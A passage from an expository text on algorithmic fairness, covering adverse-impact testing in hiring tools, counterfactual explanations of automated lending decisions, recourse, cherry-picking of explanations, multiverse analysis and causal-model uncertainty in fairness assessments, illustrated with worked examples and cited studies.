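| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 140% |
| Finance | 45 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 64% |
| Both together | 115 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 96% |

The combined figures look almost equal, but a Black applicant for a finance job is much less likely to be selected than a white one. In the real data, even grouping jobs by occupation hid most of the adverse impact. The exception was architecture and engineering, where the combined rate was below four-fifths for both Black and Asian applicants.

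At Berkeley, by contrast, the overall gap vanished within departments. So we can't assume that a finer comparison will always reveal discrimination or always explain it away. Bommasani and colleagues point out that American guidelines assess adverse impact job by job, which is a legal reason to compare applicants within each position. There is also a practical reason, since a Black applicant whom the tool rejects for a finance job gains nothing when it favors applicants for warehouse jobs.

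Analyzing results by position requires further choices. The researchers included only positions with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race, and only about 40% of all applicants had done so. A test of hundreds of positions will also flag some by chance, even if the models treat every group alike. Correcting for this statistically reduced the share of positions showing adverse impact on Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. The researchers preferred the corrected figure but noted that the uncorrected one may matter as much to a regulator deciding which employers to investigate.

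These figures don't measure what would have happened to an individual applicant had her race been different. The four-fifths rule compares groups of different people. The models received no names, and the researchers describe no test in which they changed an applicant's race. To run one, they would have had to decide how much, if at all, her play in the games would also have changed, because her score would stay the same if her play did.

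The researchers calculate that 11,513 more applications from Black people and 29,320 more from Asian people would have led to a recommendation if, for the positions with adverse impact, the models had recommended those groups at the same rate as the most selected group. This counterfactual gives totals but can't identify which applicants would have gained, because it doesn't specify how the models would have produced equal rates.

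The same study does include counterfactuals about individuals, but for these the researchers asked what would have happened if people had applied for more jobs. They sampled 1,000 applicants, and pymetrics ran their game results through 495 models, which produced usable output for 939 people. At least 52 models would have recommended each of them, although many applicants in the real data had received no recommendations.

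Holding the game results fixed is reasonable because pymetrics stores them and reuses them if someone applies again within 330 days. Assuming that people apply for every job is less realistic, since few would apply for work in distant places or unfamiliar fields. The researchers therefore also limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with a model that had actually assessed her. With that restriction, people would have needed to apply to about 25 positions to have less than a 0.1% chance of being rejected by all of them. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

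## Choosing the nearest alternative when explaining an automated decision

A tester who swaps the names on job applications chooses what to change and then sees what the employer does. A rejected applicant usually starts with the outcome she wanted and asks what would have had to be different for her to get it. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers who study causes start with the "if" part of a counterfactual and estimate the "then" part, while people who explain automated decisions start with the "then" part and search for an "if" part that leads to it.

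A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have altered the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that tells an applicant it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000, and would have offered her one if she had earned £45,000. She can understand this without knowing how the system works, which may involve millions of numbers. But other changes would probably have got her the loan too, so someone has to choose which one to tell her. The usual choice is the nearest change, so designers have to define "nearest", as philosophers did for possible worlds.

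### Computing an explanation

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a very simple formula, in thousands of dollars:

Score = income − debt

The pass mark is 30. Elena has an income of 40 and a debt of 20, so she scores 20 and fails. She would have passed if her income had been 10 higher or her debt 10 lower.

Wachter and colleagues find the nearest change by looking for the altered record x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

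λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual record, f(x′) is the score the system would give the altered record, and y′ is the score she needs. The first term penalises missing that score, and d is the distance between the two records. The number λ sets how heavily a miss counts. The computer finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats the search until the score is close enough to the target. With the distance described below, the search would raise Elena's income by only 7.5 when λ is 0.01, too little to pass, and by 9.975 when λ is 1.

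For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature (each item in the record, such as income) by that feature's median absolute deviation, or MAD, and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD measures how much a feature typically varies. If five applicants have incomes of 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100, the median income is 40, and the incomes differ from it by 20, 10, 0, 20 and 60. The MAD is the median of these differences, which is 20. It would still be 20 if the richest applicant earned 1,000, so one unusual applicant has little effect on the scale.

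If the MAD for debt is 5, raising Elena's income by 10 has a distance of 10/20 = 0.5, and cutting her debt by 10 has a distance of 10/5 = 2. The explanation will therefore be about her income.

Adding up absolute changes also tends to produce short explanations, which change few features. If we squared each scaled change before adding, the nearest alternative would raise Elena's income by about 9.4 and cut her debt by about 0.6. Squaring gives large changes disproportionate weight, so spreading some of the change to a second feature reduces the distance. With absolute changes, shifting any of the change from income to debt increases the distance.

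Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would have given each of five students an average prediction. At first the search proposed meaningless values for race, such as −0.3 on a scale where 0 meant white and 1 meant Black, so they required it to be one or the other. These are the results for one Black student:

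| Distance | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (actual record) | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared changes, not scaled | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared changes, scaled | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Absolute changes, divided by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

Grade averages cover a much narrower range than exam scores, so without scaling, the search counted a change of two grade points as small and produced an average far outside the normal range. Under every distance measure, the search changed the student's race, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues define an explanation as holding all other variables constant, so we can't infer what grades this student would have had if they had grown up white.

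Their search also has technical limits. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) points out that it needs a model and a distance that change smoothly, and cannot guarantee finding the nearest alternative. The paper's own method turns the model, the distance and any further requirements into logical formulas, and gives them to a program that solves such problems. This makes the search more reliable, but someone still has to choose the distance.

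### Scale, number of changes and plausibility

Suppose Elena applies to a second lender that uses the same formula and pass mark. Its customers have similar incomes but very different debts, so the MAD is 5 for income and 10 for debt.

| | Distance of raising income by 10 | Distance of cutting debt by 10 | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lender | 0.5 | 2 | income |
| Second lender | 2 | 1 | debt |

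The two lenders treat Elena identically, but their explanations differ because their other customers vary by different amounts. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a similar pair of lenders. A year in a job is equivalent to $5,000 of annual income in one lender's data and $10,000 in the other's.

Barocas and colleagues call such scales "somewhat arbitrary" for someone who has to act on the explanation, and suggest measuring how much money, effort or time a change would take her. Elena might cut her debt by 10 in a week by selling her car, but need two years of evening classes to earn 10 more. The first lender would still tell her about her income. Its MAD measures how much its customers vary, and using it to measure how hard a change would be for Elena requires a further judgment.

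The formula also fails when a feature's MAD is zero, because it divides by the MAD. If more than half of a lender's applicants have never gone bankrupt, the MAD for past bankruptcies is zero, and the designer has to choose another divisor.

A designer might avoid having to scale features by counting how many change. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this changes the answer. A system refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. It would have approved her if she had been a man and earned €3,000 more. It would also have approved her if she had been a year older, had a permanent job, and earned €1,000 more. The first alternative is nearer if we count features, because it changes two rather than three. But under a common distance measure that scales each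 feature from 0 to 1, the second is nearer, at 1.025 compared with 1.044, and the explanation leaves out her sex.

Oddly, that scaling makes changing the woman's sex count as much as changing her income by €10,000, the gap between the lowest and highest incomes in the records being compared. We can't determine statistically whether the two changes should count equally, because nobody can say how many euros of income are equivalent to being a man.

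Designers often want the altered record to be plausible too, meaning that it resembles records of real people. This rules out advice such as waiting 200 years for a loan, an example from *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2024). Some methods guarantee plausibility by using the record of an actual person who got the desired decision, but that person usually differs from the applicant in many ways. In the paper's tests, one method that picked the nearest real person changed about 44% of the features on average, while a version designed to change few features changed about 15%.

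Plausibility also depends on who is in the data. If few people over 50 in the lender's records have changed careers, the search may reject a career change for a 52-year-old as unrealistic, even if she has already accepted a new job.

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) lists these requirements among the most common, along with actionability, which bars changes to features that a person cannot alter. The requirements often conflict, so a designer has to decide how to combine them. Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, found that researchers rarely justify the combination they use.

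Offering several explanations helps, as Wachter and colleagues recommend. Elena could learn that either 10 more in income or 10 less in debt would have been enough, and decide which is easier. Lenders may resist because each additional explanation reveals more of the model. From those two explanations, Elena could guess that the lender weighs a dollar of income and a dollar of debt equally.

### When one change causes another

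So far we have held Elena's debt fixed while raising her income. But people who earn more may use some of the money to repay what they owe. Suppose each extra unit of income cuts Elena's debt by 0.25. We can write this as a small structural causal model:

Debt = U − 0.25 × income

Her record gives 20 = U − 10, so U = 30. If we intervene to raise her income by 8, her debt falls to 30 − 12 = 18.

| Change | Income | Debt | Score |
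|---|---|---|---|
| Income rises by 10, debt held fixed | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Income rises by 8, debt responds | 48 | 18 | 30 |
| Income rises by 10, debt responds | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 |

Elena therefore needs to earn only 8 more, so an explanation that held her debt fixed would overstate the increase she needs. In other cases it could understate it. If a higher income led her to take on 0.25 more debt for each extra unit she earned, she would need to earn about 13.3 more. Telling her that 10 was enough would mislead her, because her debt would then be 22.5 and her score only 27.5.

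Recourse is what a person can do to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. The computer scientist Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues distinguish it from explanation. As *Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh 2024) summarises their work, a "contrastive explanation" describes how a model's output depends on its inputs, while a "consequential recommendation" also needs information about how those inputs depend on one another in the world. To compute a recommendation, we choose the least burdensome action whose combined effects would bring the applicant up to the pass mark.

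This approach requires us to say which changes count toward the distance. Raising Elena's income by 8 has a distance of 0.4 on the first lender's scale. If we also count the resulting fall of 2 in her debt, the total is 0.8, which is more than the 0.5 for raising her income by 10 with debt held fixed. For advice, it makes more sense to count only what Elena has to do, because her debt then falls without further action.

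Wachter and colleagues knowingly treated features as independent, arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public. They also point out that people can use an explanation to check a record for errors. If the lender recorded Elena's debt as 20 when it was 10, correcting the mistake would change nothing else about her, so it is right to hold her income fixed. The same person may therefore need one calculation to find out whether a mistake affected the decision and another to plan what to do next.

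Even a correct causal model of income and debt can lead to bad advice, because a change that raises the score may not make the applicant better able to repay. Shmueli and colleagues explain that a predictive model relies on correlations in its training data, which may not reflect causes. If people who apply from a laptop repay more often than those who apply by phone, a model might give laptop users a higher score. Elena could then pass by applying from a borrowed laptop. Whether to offer this as recourse depends on whether we want to help her get the loan or become able to repay it.

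### Four hidden assumptions

Barocas and colleagues argue that explanations of this kind rest on four assumptions that designers rarely justify:

- Each recommended change corresponds clearly to something a person can do.
- The distribution of the training data is enough to put different features on a common scale.
- The explanation can ignore decisions in other areas of the person's life.
- The model stays the same over time, keeps rewarding movement in the recommended direction, and has only two possible outcomes.

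The scales used by Elena's two lenders show the problem with relying on training data. Another problem is that Elena can't raise her income directly. She could look for another job, ask for a raise or work more hours, and each may affect other features too. Suppose a third lender adds one point for every year in the applicant's current job and sets the pass mark at 35. Elena has been in her job for five years, so she scores 40 − 20 + 5 = 25. The lender tells her that she would have passed with 10 more income. If she moves to a job that pays 10 more, she loses her five points and scores only 30. If she stays for two more years and gets raises totalling 8, she scores 48 − 20 + 7 = 35 and passes, provided her debt stays at 20. An explanation that doesn't mention time in the job gives her no reason to avoid changing jobs.

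Timing also matters. Barocas and colleagues describe a loan applicant who could qualify by earning $5,000 more or by staying in the same job for six more months. If getting the raise would take six months of hard work, he may as well just stay in his job. If he needs the loan now and can move to a better-paid job at once, income is the more useful feature to mention.

Advice that helps someone get a loan can be bad for other parts of their life. An applicant who plans to change jobs for better health insurance would be unwise to stay just because a lender told her that longer employment would help. She may also prefer raising her income to a nearer change, because the extra money is useful whether or not she gets the loan.

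Lenders also retrain their models regularly. If Elena spends two years raising her income by 10 and the pass mark has risen to 35 by then, she will fail again. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues propose that the law should treat an explanation as a promise that the lender has to honour even after the model changes. That would protect Elena, but the lender might have raised the pass mark for a good reason, such as a recession. A promise with an expiry date seems a reasonable compromise.

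Advice to increase or decrease something can also mislead. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant advised to stay longer in a job could stay too long and end up worse off. Loan decisions are also rarely just yes or no, because interest rates vary. An explanation of how to qualify at a high rate may be useless to a cautious borrower who would accept only a low one, and a lender that chooses which rate to explain can choose the one that earns it the most.

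### Who decides what an applicant can change?

Designers usually exclude some features from the search because nobody can deliberately change them. Age is the standard example, although a designer may let it increase because people get older. Many other features are harder to classify. A person can change religion, get divorced or move away from elderly parents, but a lender should not recommend any of these. A designer who marks such a feature "unchangeable" is judging what people should have to do, even though the label implies that change is impossible.

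Calling a feature changeable also involves a judgment. Suppose Elena works part-time because she looks after her father. Telling her that she would have got the loan if she worked full-time implies that she is free to change her hours and that the next step is up to her. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh give the example of a teacher who is told that she would have got a loan with a career in engineering, but who may face discrimination or lack the money to retrain. They add that advice to cut "non-essential" spending might include church donations or family gatherings that matter a great deal to the person.

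Choosing a distance measure can involve the same kind of judgment. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2025) test lending models by matching each applicant with the most similar person from another group, and measure similarity only on features they consider financial. To count as financial, a feature must reflect ability to repay, be legal to use, and not be a strong proxy for a protected attribute. Income and credit score qualify, while home address and place of education generally do not. These criteria are sensible, but someone who thinks low incomes also reflect discrimination would object to including income.

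Barring a feature from changing can keep an applicant from learning whether the decision was fair. If Wachter and colleagues had barred race from changing, they would have told the Black law student only about grades and exam scores. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations designed to identify easy changes may hide that a decision depended largely on race, and lead people to believe that their own choices were responsible.

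One remedy is to run the search twice, once with every feature free to change and once with only those the applicant can reasonably act on. She could use the first result to decide whether to complain and the second to decide what to change. But the first result may omit race only because some other change was nearer. And if race is not an input to the model, no explanation will mention it, even if the model relies heavily on neighbourhood.

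A lender could also ask applicants what they can change. Elena would then have to tell the lender about her father, and others would have to reveal an illness or a plan to have children. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox of autonomy, because a lender has to intrude on people's lives to give them advice that respects their choices. People also share private information with lawyers to get advice, but lawyers have a duty to act in their clients' interests, and lenders generally do not.

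### How often do the methods disagree?

With so many choices involved, different methods will probably explain the same decision differently. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, compared methods on one refused applicant in a set of Australian credit records. SEDC changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, and DiCE changed only the amount of other investments. WIT changed all fourteen features, including sex, and GeCo found no explanation.

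Brughmans and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale. They trained two kinds of model on each of 40 data sets, then explained 200 decisions per model with ten counterfactual methods and two non-counterfactual methods, for a total of 192,000 explanations. For each decision, they asked what share of the features someone could keep out of the explanation, or bring into it, just by choosing among the ten counterfactual methods.

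| | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Features that at least one method left out | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Features that at least one method included | 62.1% | 63.3% |

(A random forest combines the results of many decision trees.)

The first row is not very surprising, because a method that changes only 15% of the features leaves out the other 85%, and many of those may have had no influence on the decision. The second row is more informative, because every included feature was part of a change that would have reversed the decision. On average, a provider could therefore bring more than three-fifths of the features into an explanation without saying anything false, though the share ranged from about 20% to 100% across data sets.

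Methods with the same aim also disagreed. DiCE and SEDC both look for small changes, but for the random forests, 71% of the features in DiCE's explanations were missing from SEDC's. Two closely related versions of a method called NICE gave very similar results, even though one was designed to minimise distance and the other the number of changes. The kind of model made little difference, so the disagreement seems to come mainly from the methods and the data.

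Disagreement among explanations can be harmless. If a doctor and a patient both want the patient to recover, they can look at several explanations and use the most helpful. But a bank and an applicant who suspects discrimination have opposing interests, and the bank usually decides which explanation the applicant sees. Even people with no wish to mislead may choose an explanation casually. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2024) surveyed data scientists and found that they often relied on ad hoc rules of thumb when explanations conflicted.

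### Choosing an explanation after seeing the options

Goethals and colleagues suggest three reasons why a provider might choose an explanation that suits it: to avoid liability, to promote its beliefs, or to make money. Suppose Elena's first lender also sells debt consolidation loans. On its own scale, the nearest change is to her income, but it would rather talk about her debt. It could recalculate the MADs using only applicants from her branch, find that they are 5 and 10, and truthfully tell her that cutting her debt was the nearest change when measured against people like her.

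Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher under the rule the provider was supposed to follow. They tested how easily an auditor could catch this, using the income records from Chiappa and Gillam's test. Their imagined provider used DiCE, which is partly random, to generate ten explanations for each person, and secretly avoided any that changed sex, marital status or family relationship.

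When the provider claimed to choose the explanation at the smallest distance, the auditor could see that many of his explanations were further away than necessary. When he claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, the auditor checked ten people and found nothing wrong. She had to check 100 people to find eight for whom he had passed over a better explanation. Many explanations tie on the number of changes, so the provider could often avoid the sensitive features without breaking his stated rule.

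The auditor in this test had the model, the method and the ten random starting points. Her work would have been much harder without the starting points. Hinns and colleagues made 100 comparisons between a search that could change any feature and one that could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 of them, the restricted search changed fewer features on average, even though it had fewer options. DiCE stops at the first change that works, so luck can matter more than the restriction. These figures come from one set of records and one method. A method that always found the true optimum would leave less room for luck, but the provider could still choose a convenient distance after seeing the results, as Elena's lender did. An auditor who checked only that the explanation followed the stated rule would not notice this.

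### Advice or understanding?

Some writers think that explanations should above all give people recourse. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh set out this position before arguing against it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano make the philosophical case for recourse, arguing that people have plans that matter to them and need to know what will make those plans succeed. Someone with recourse knows how to obtain a good decision in a range of circumstances, not just how to get one decision reversed. Designers can also adapt such explanations to what each person is willing to do, which may give people a greater sense of control.

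Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think understanding should come first. In their example, a bank's system refuses a loan to a 65-year-old, mainly because of age. Two counterfactuals are true:

- The bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had been five to ten years younger.
- It would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 a year more.

Only the second gives the applicant something to do, but it hides the main reason for the refusal. An applicant who knew about the first might challenge the bank for age discrimination.

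They also object that advice can shift responsibility. Suppose a fire spreads quickly through an apartment building because the developer used flammable materials that broke the safety rules. The landlord could truthfully tell tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had installed fountains along the walls instead of keeping furniture and books there. Tenants could act on this in their next apartment, but it is absurd as an explanation because the developer was at fault. Similarly, an explanation that tells applicants how to adapt to a biased system treats the system as acceptable.

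They also worry about what they call explanation hacking. A single decision may have thousands of true counterfactuals, and someone who searches them for one that suits a purpose will probably find it. They compare this to researchers reanalysing their data until a result looks statistically significant. They argue that recourse makes the problem worse because it encourages designers to tailor explanations to different people's interests.

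The example of the 65-year-old is a strong argument against giving *only* advice, but a weaker one for ranking understanding above recourse, since the bank could both explain its decision and give advice. Someone who needs to pay for urgent repairs may care more about getting a loan next month than about winning a complaint next year. A regulator investigating the bank would care more about the complaint.

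Putting understanding first also requires a way to identify the main reasons for a decision. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want explanations to capture the "core" features on which a decision depends. They leave the method to future research and acknowledge that philosophers disagree about what belongs to the core. For the 65-year-old, they stipulate that age had the most weight. But Elena's lender gives income and debt equal weight, so we have to compare her with somebody else to say which was the main reason she was refused. American lenders have faced this problem for decades.

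### What lenders have to tell applicants

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that this did not amount to a binding right to an explanation, and proposed counterfactual explanations that companies could provide voluntarily. The EU Court of Justice has since interpreted the law more broadly. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough.

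The Court added that it might be sufficient to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual explanation does this, so telling Elena that she would have passed if her income had been 10 higher could largely meet the duty. But the Court did not specify a distance or which variations to report, so a lender could apparently tell her about her debt instead. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

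American credit law requires lenders to explain a refusal with reasons instead of variations. When Barocas and colleagues described the rules, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, required a lender that refused credit to disclose the "actual reasons", including every factor that was a principal reason. In practice lenders gave no more than four. A reason could be as brief as "length of residence", and the lender did not have to say whether it was too short or too long, or by how much. An applicant like the 65-year-old might learn what counted against her, but not what would have changed the decision.

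The official commentary on the regulation suggested that a lender could find the principal reasons in two ways. It could look for the factors on which an applicant fell furthest below the average of people who had just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose that people who just passed averaged 45 in income and 14 in debt, while all applicants averaged 60 and 18.

| Elena compared with | Shortfall in income | Excess debt | Principal reason |
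|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who just passed | 5 | 6 | debt |
| All applicants | 20 | 2 | income |

Neither method requires a search for the nearest change, but both require choosing whom to compare Elena with. A lender could follow the commentary using either method, but the two could lead Elena to work on different problems.

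## Testing and recording the choices

Elena can't dispute her lender's choice of comparison group unless she knows that the lender made one. She also needs to know whether a different choice would have given her a different reason, since otherwise she has nothing to dispute. Whoever did the calculation can usually find this out in three steps:

1. List the choices that someone could defend without knowing which answer they lead to.
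2. Recompute the answer under each combination of choices.
3. Report which choices change the verdict and which make no difference.

### When would Ruth have passed?

Ruth, who scored 70 when the pass mark was 75, makes a good first case because the list is short. We assumed earlier that belonging to her group reduces people's experience by two years. In a real dispute, that figure would be an estimate and the two sides would probably disagree about it, so let d be the number of years lost. Each year is worth five points, and letting her neighbourhood change adds four points.

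| What we let change with her group | Ruth's score | When she passes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 70 | never |
| Neighbourhood | 74 | never |
| Experience | 70 + 5d | when d is at least 1 |
| Both | 74 + 5d | when d is at least 0.2 |

Suppose two investigators agree that only Ruth's experience should change, but one estimates d at 0.6 and the other at 2. She scores 73 on the first estimate and 80 on the second. This disagreement is factual, and they could investigate it by comparing the careers of people in and outside the group. They would have to decide whether to compare only people with the same schooling, which would leave out any experience that members lost through worse schools. Such a study gives an average, and Ruth may have lost more or less.

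Suppose both investigators accept a d of 2, but one would hold experience fixed because customers need experienced staff. Ruth then fails, and another study of careers would not help, because nobody disputes the figures. The investigators need an argument about what the job requires and how far one employer should make up for what others did. That argument may depend partly on other facts, such as how quickly new staff learn the job.

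The table also shows which disputes they don't need to settle. If they agree to hold experience fixed, they don't need to estimate d. If they let experience change and d is at least 1, Ruth passes whatever they decide about her neighbourhood. The neighbourhood matters only when d is at least 0.2 but less than 1.

Ruth's four points for neighbourhood also depend on an estimate. If group membership lowers the neighbourhood rating by g points, letting the rating change adds 0.2g to her score. We assumed g was 20. If it is 10, she needs a d of at least 0.6 to pass when both change. If it is 25 or more, she passes when only the rating changes, so the "never" in the second row depends on the evidence that g is below 25.

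A statement such as "Ruth passes if experience counts and d is at least 1" is more useful than the percentage of combinations in which she passes, because that percentage depends on which values of d we list. If we try d at 0.1, 0.6 and 2 in each of the four rows, she passes in three of twelve combinations, or 25%. Adding 2.5 and 3 to the list raises this to seven of twenty, or 35%, although nobody has learned anything about her. An investigator who can't narrow the list any further should call the verdict indeterminate, following supervaluation.

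### Longer lists

Real systems involve far more choices, and people make many of them without noticing. To address this problem, psychologists developed multiverse analysis, which means rerunning an analysis under every combination of reasonable choices. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) adapted it to fairness tests in *One Model Many Scores*. They used American census data to predict which people on low incomes had public health insurance. Nine design choices, such as whether to include race and how to group ages, gave them 61,440 versions of the system.

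Simson and colleagues scored each version by how much its error rates differed between racial groups, from 0 for no difference to 1 for the largest possible. They then varied the test without changing the versions. For example, they could compare white people with everyone else or compare every group separately, leave out the smallest groups, or test only on people in Los Angeles. For 94.51% of the versions, these changes moved the fairness score by at least 0.9. A company could therefore choose a test that makes a discriminatory system look fair, which they call "fairness hacking".

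Part of that movement is probably noise. When they compared every group separately, the score was the largest gap between any two groups, and the smallest group made up about 0.01% of the records. Error rates in such a small group can be extreme by chance. But a company looking for a flattering score can still exploit that noise.

The most influential design choice was how to split the records between building the system and testing it. Few people would have listed that as a moral choice, which is a good reason to start with a long list. The calculation need not be long, because a random 1% of the versions gave almost the same estimates of which choices mattered most as the full set.

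A long list can also mislead if the calculations on it estimate different effects. Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, gives the example of estimating how much union membership raises wages, where researchers have to decide whether to hold occupation and industry fixed. They should if these affect both who joins a union and what people earn, but if joining changes people's occupations, holding occupation fixed removes part of the effect. When Okubo pooled every combination of controls, about one in five estimates was negative and the finding looked fragile.

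Okubo then sorted the estimates by causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects, and kept only the combinations that were valid under each graph. The estimate was positive and statistically significant under all six graphs for which the data could determine the effect. Under a seventh, where occupation influences union membership and union membership later influences occupation, no choice of controls would isolate the effect. The results had seemed fragile largely because a question about occupation and industry was unsettled.

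In another of Okubo's examples, estimates of a job training programme's effect on earnings ranged from a loss of about $8,500 to a gain of about $1,700. The negative estimates came from calculations that ignored earnings before the programme. Okubo found no account of who joined the programme that would justify ignoring them, and under the defensible graphs the estimates were near a gain of $1,000. Including an indefensible choice for the sake of completeness can therefore make a fairly solid result look uncertain.

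Okubo also measures how much of the spread in the estimates comes from differences between graphs. Suppose one analyst treats the whole gap in experience as an effect of Ruth's group. Another thinks half of the gap exists because more of the group's members come from a region with few jobs, where Ruth would have grown up anyway. Both analysts let everything that depends on her group change.

| | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
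|---|---|---|---|
| Whole gap is an effect of the group | 83 | 84 | 85 |
| Half the gap comes from the region | 78.5 | 79 | 79.5 |

About 94% of the variance in these scores comes from the difference between the two graphs. But Ruth passes in all six cases, so the analysts can decide about her without settling their disagreement. They would have to settle it for someone who needed 12 more points.

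### Fairness under several causal models

We can try to build a formula that is fair under several causal models, instead of checking an existing one under each. *When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017), a second paper by the researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, takes up this approach. It describes three ways people can disagree about a model. They may draw different arrows, make different assumptions about hidden variables, or disagree about which pathways should carry the effects of the change.

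Suppose Ruth's employer doesn't know whether d is 1 or 2. Leaving the group would add 9 points to her original score if d is 1 and 14 if d is 2, so no single bonus for the group's members would make the formula fair in both models. The employer could make it exactly fair in both by ignoring experience, since the models are otherwise the same. If a third model included a different effect on neighbourhood, the employer would have to ignore neighbourhood too, and then everyone would get the same score. Russell and colleagues make the general point that as we add models, eventually only a constant prediction is fair in all of them.

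They therefore settle for approximate fairness. Changing the protected attribute must not change a prediction by more than ε. If the model leaves a person's background factors uncertain, this limit must hold with probability at least 1 − δ. A bonus of 11.5 for Ruth's group would be wrong by 2.5 points in each model, so it satisfies the requirement if ε is 2.5.

Russell and colleagues argue against averaging, although it would be simpler, because the result can be wrong whichever value of d is correct. If the employer thought there was an 80% chance that d was 2, the average bonus would be 13, which would be off by one point if d was 2 and by four if it was 1. They add that a regulator may want a limit on the worst case.

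They tested their method on the law school records and on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, using two causal models for each. Their predictions became less accurate as they tightened ε. For the defendants, predictions made under even quite strict limits were clearly better than giving everyone the same prediction.

The method needs a finite list of candidate models to start from. In comments published by NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer objected that the researchers claimed to learn a fair predictor "without knowing the true causal model" but still required this list. The criticism is reasonable, and it applies equally to the three steps at the start of this section.

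### Uncertain graphs

A program can produce such a list by searching the data for graphs. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, start with a few restrictions, such as a rule that nothing else in the data can cause a person's race. They draw repeated random samples from the records, run the search on each, and keep every graph it finds. They then calculate each person's counterfactual prediction under every graph and report how much the results vary.

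Their test on invented data shows how much the restrictions matter. They trained a simple classifier on two features and estimated what share of its negative predictions would become positive if people's protected attribute changed. The estimate was 58% (95% interval: 50% to 67%) when they required only that the attribute come before both features in the causal order. It was 0.4% (0% to 7%) when they instead banned any arrow from the attribute to the first feature. An auditor using the same data and classifier could have reported either result with confidence.

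They also trained three classifiers on the Broward County records to predict reoffending, without using race as an input. They assumed that race, age and sex come first in the causal order and do not affect one another. Of the white defendants predicted not to reoffend, between 27% and 42%, depending on the classifier, would have received the opposite prediction if they had been Black. The intervals around these figures were narrow, but they cover only uncertainty about the causal graph and assume no hidden common causes.

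The choice of search program also affects the result. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, ran three programs on the census income records that Chiappa and Gillam used. The first found a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect routes. The second found a direct arrow from sex but no route from race. The third found a route only from marital status and could not establish one from sex or race. Someone who had used only the second program might have reported that race has no effect on income.

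### Bounds where the data cannot fix a value

Even with the right graph and unlimited data, we may not be able to calculate a counterfactual exactly. Suppose 40 of every 100 members of Ruth's group pass, and we know that 70 would have passed outside it. We want to know how many of the 60 who failed would have passed outside the group. The answer is 30 if everyone who passed would still have passed, but 60 if 30 of those who passed would have failed. We observe each person in only one group, so we can't determine from the data where between 30 and 60 the answer lies. Partial identification means calculating such a range instead of assuming a single value. If we add the assumption that leaving the group would never have hurt anyone's result, the answer is exactly 30.

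In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) developed a method for harder cases. It tries many possible distributions of the hidden factors and many possible equations, keeps those that fit the data, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. They used it on the scores that the COMPAS tool itself gave defendants in Broward County. The effect of sex through charges and prior convictions could be anywhere from lowering the chance of a high score by 6 percentage points to raising it by 17, so they drew no firm conclusion about it.

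For race, they calculated that the scores met the definition of counterfactual fairness, because their graph had no route of arrows from race to the score. They estimated that Black defendants were 23 to 28 percentage points more likely to get a high score, and attributed this difference to hidden common causes of race and the score. They still regard the difference as unfair, because the tool might be using race-related information such as where people live. They warn that the choice of measure can lead to "divergent conclusions".

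Three analyses of the same county's records therefore reached different results. Nabi and Shpitser found a large direct effect of race in their approximation of the tool, Valério and colleagues found large effects in classifiers they had trained themselves, and Rho and colleagues found none in the actual scores. The analyses examined different things, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. But the finding of no effect also depends on the doubtful assumption that there is no arrow from race to prior convictions. Someone who thinks that police stop people *because* they are Black would draw that arrow, and would then have no reason to expect an effect of zero.

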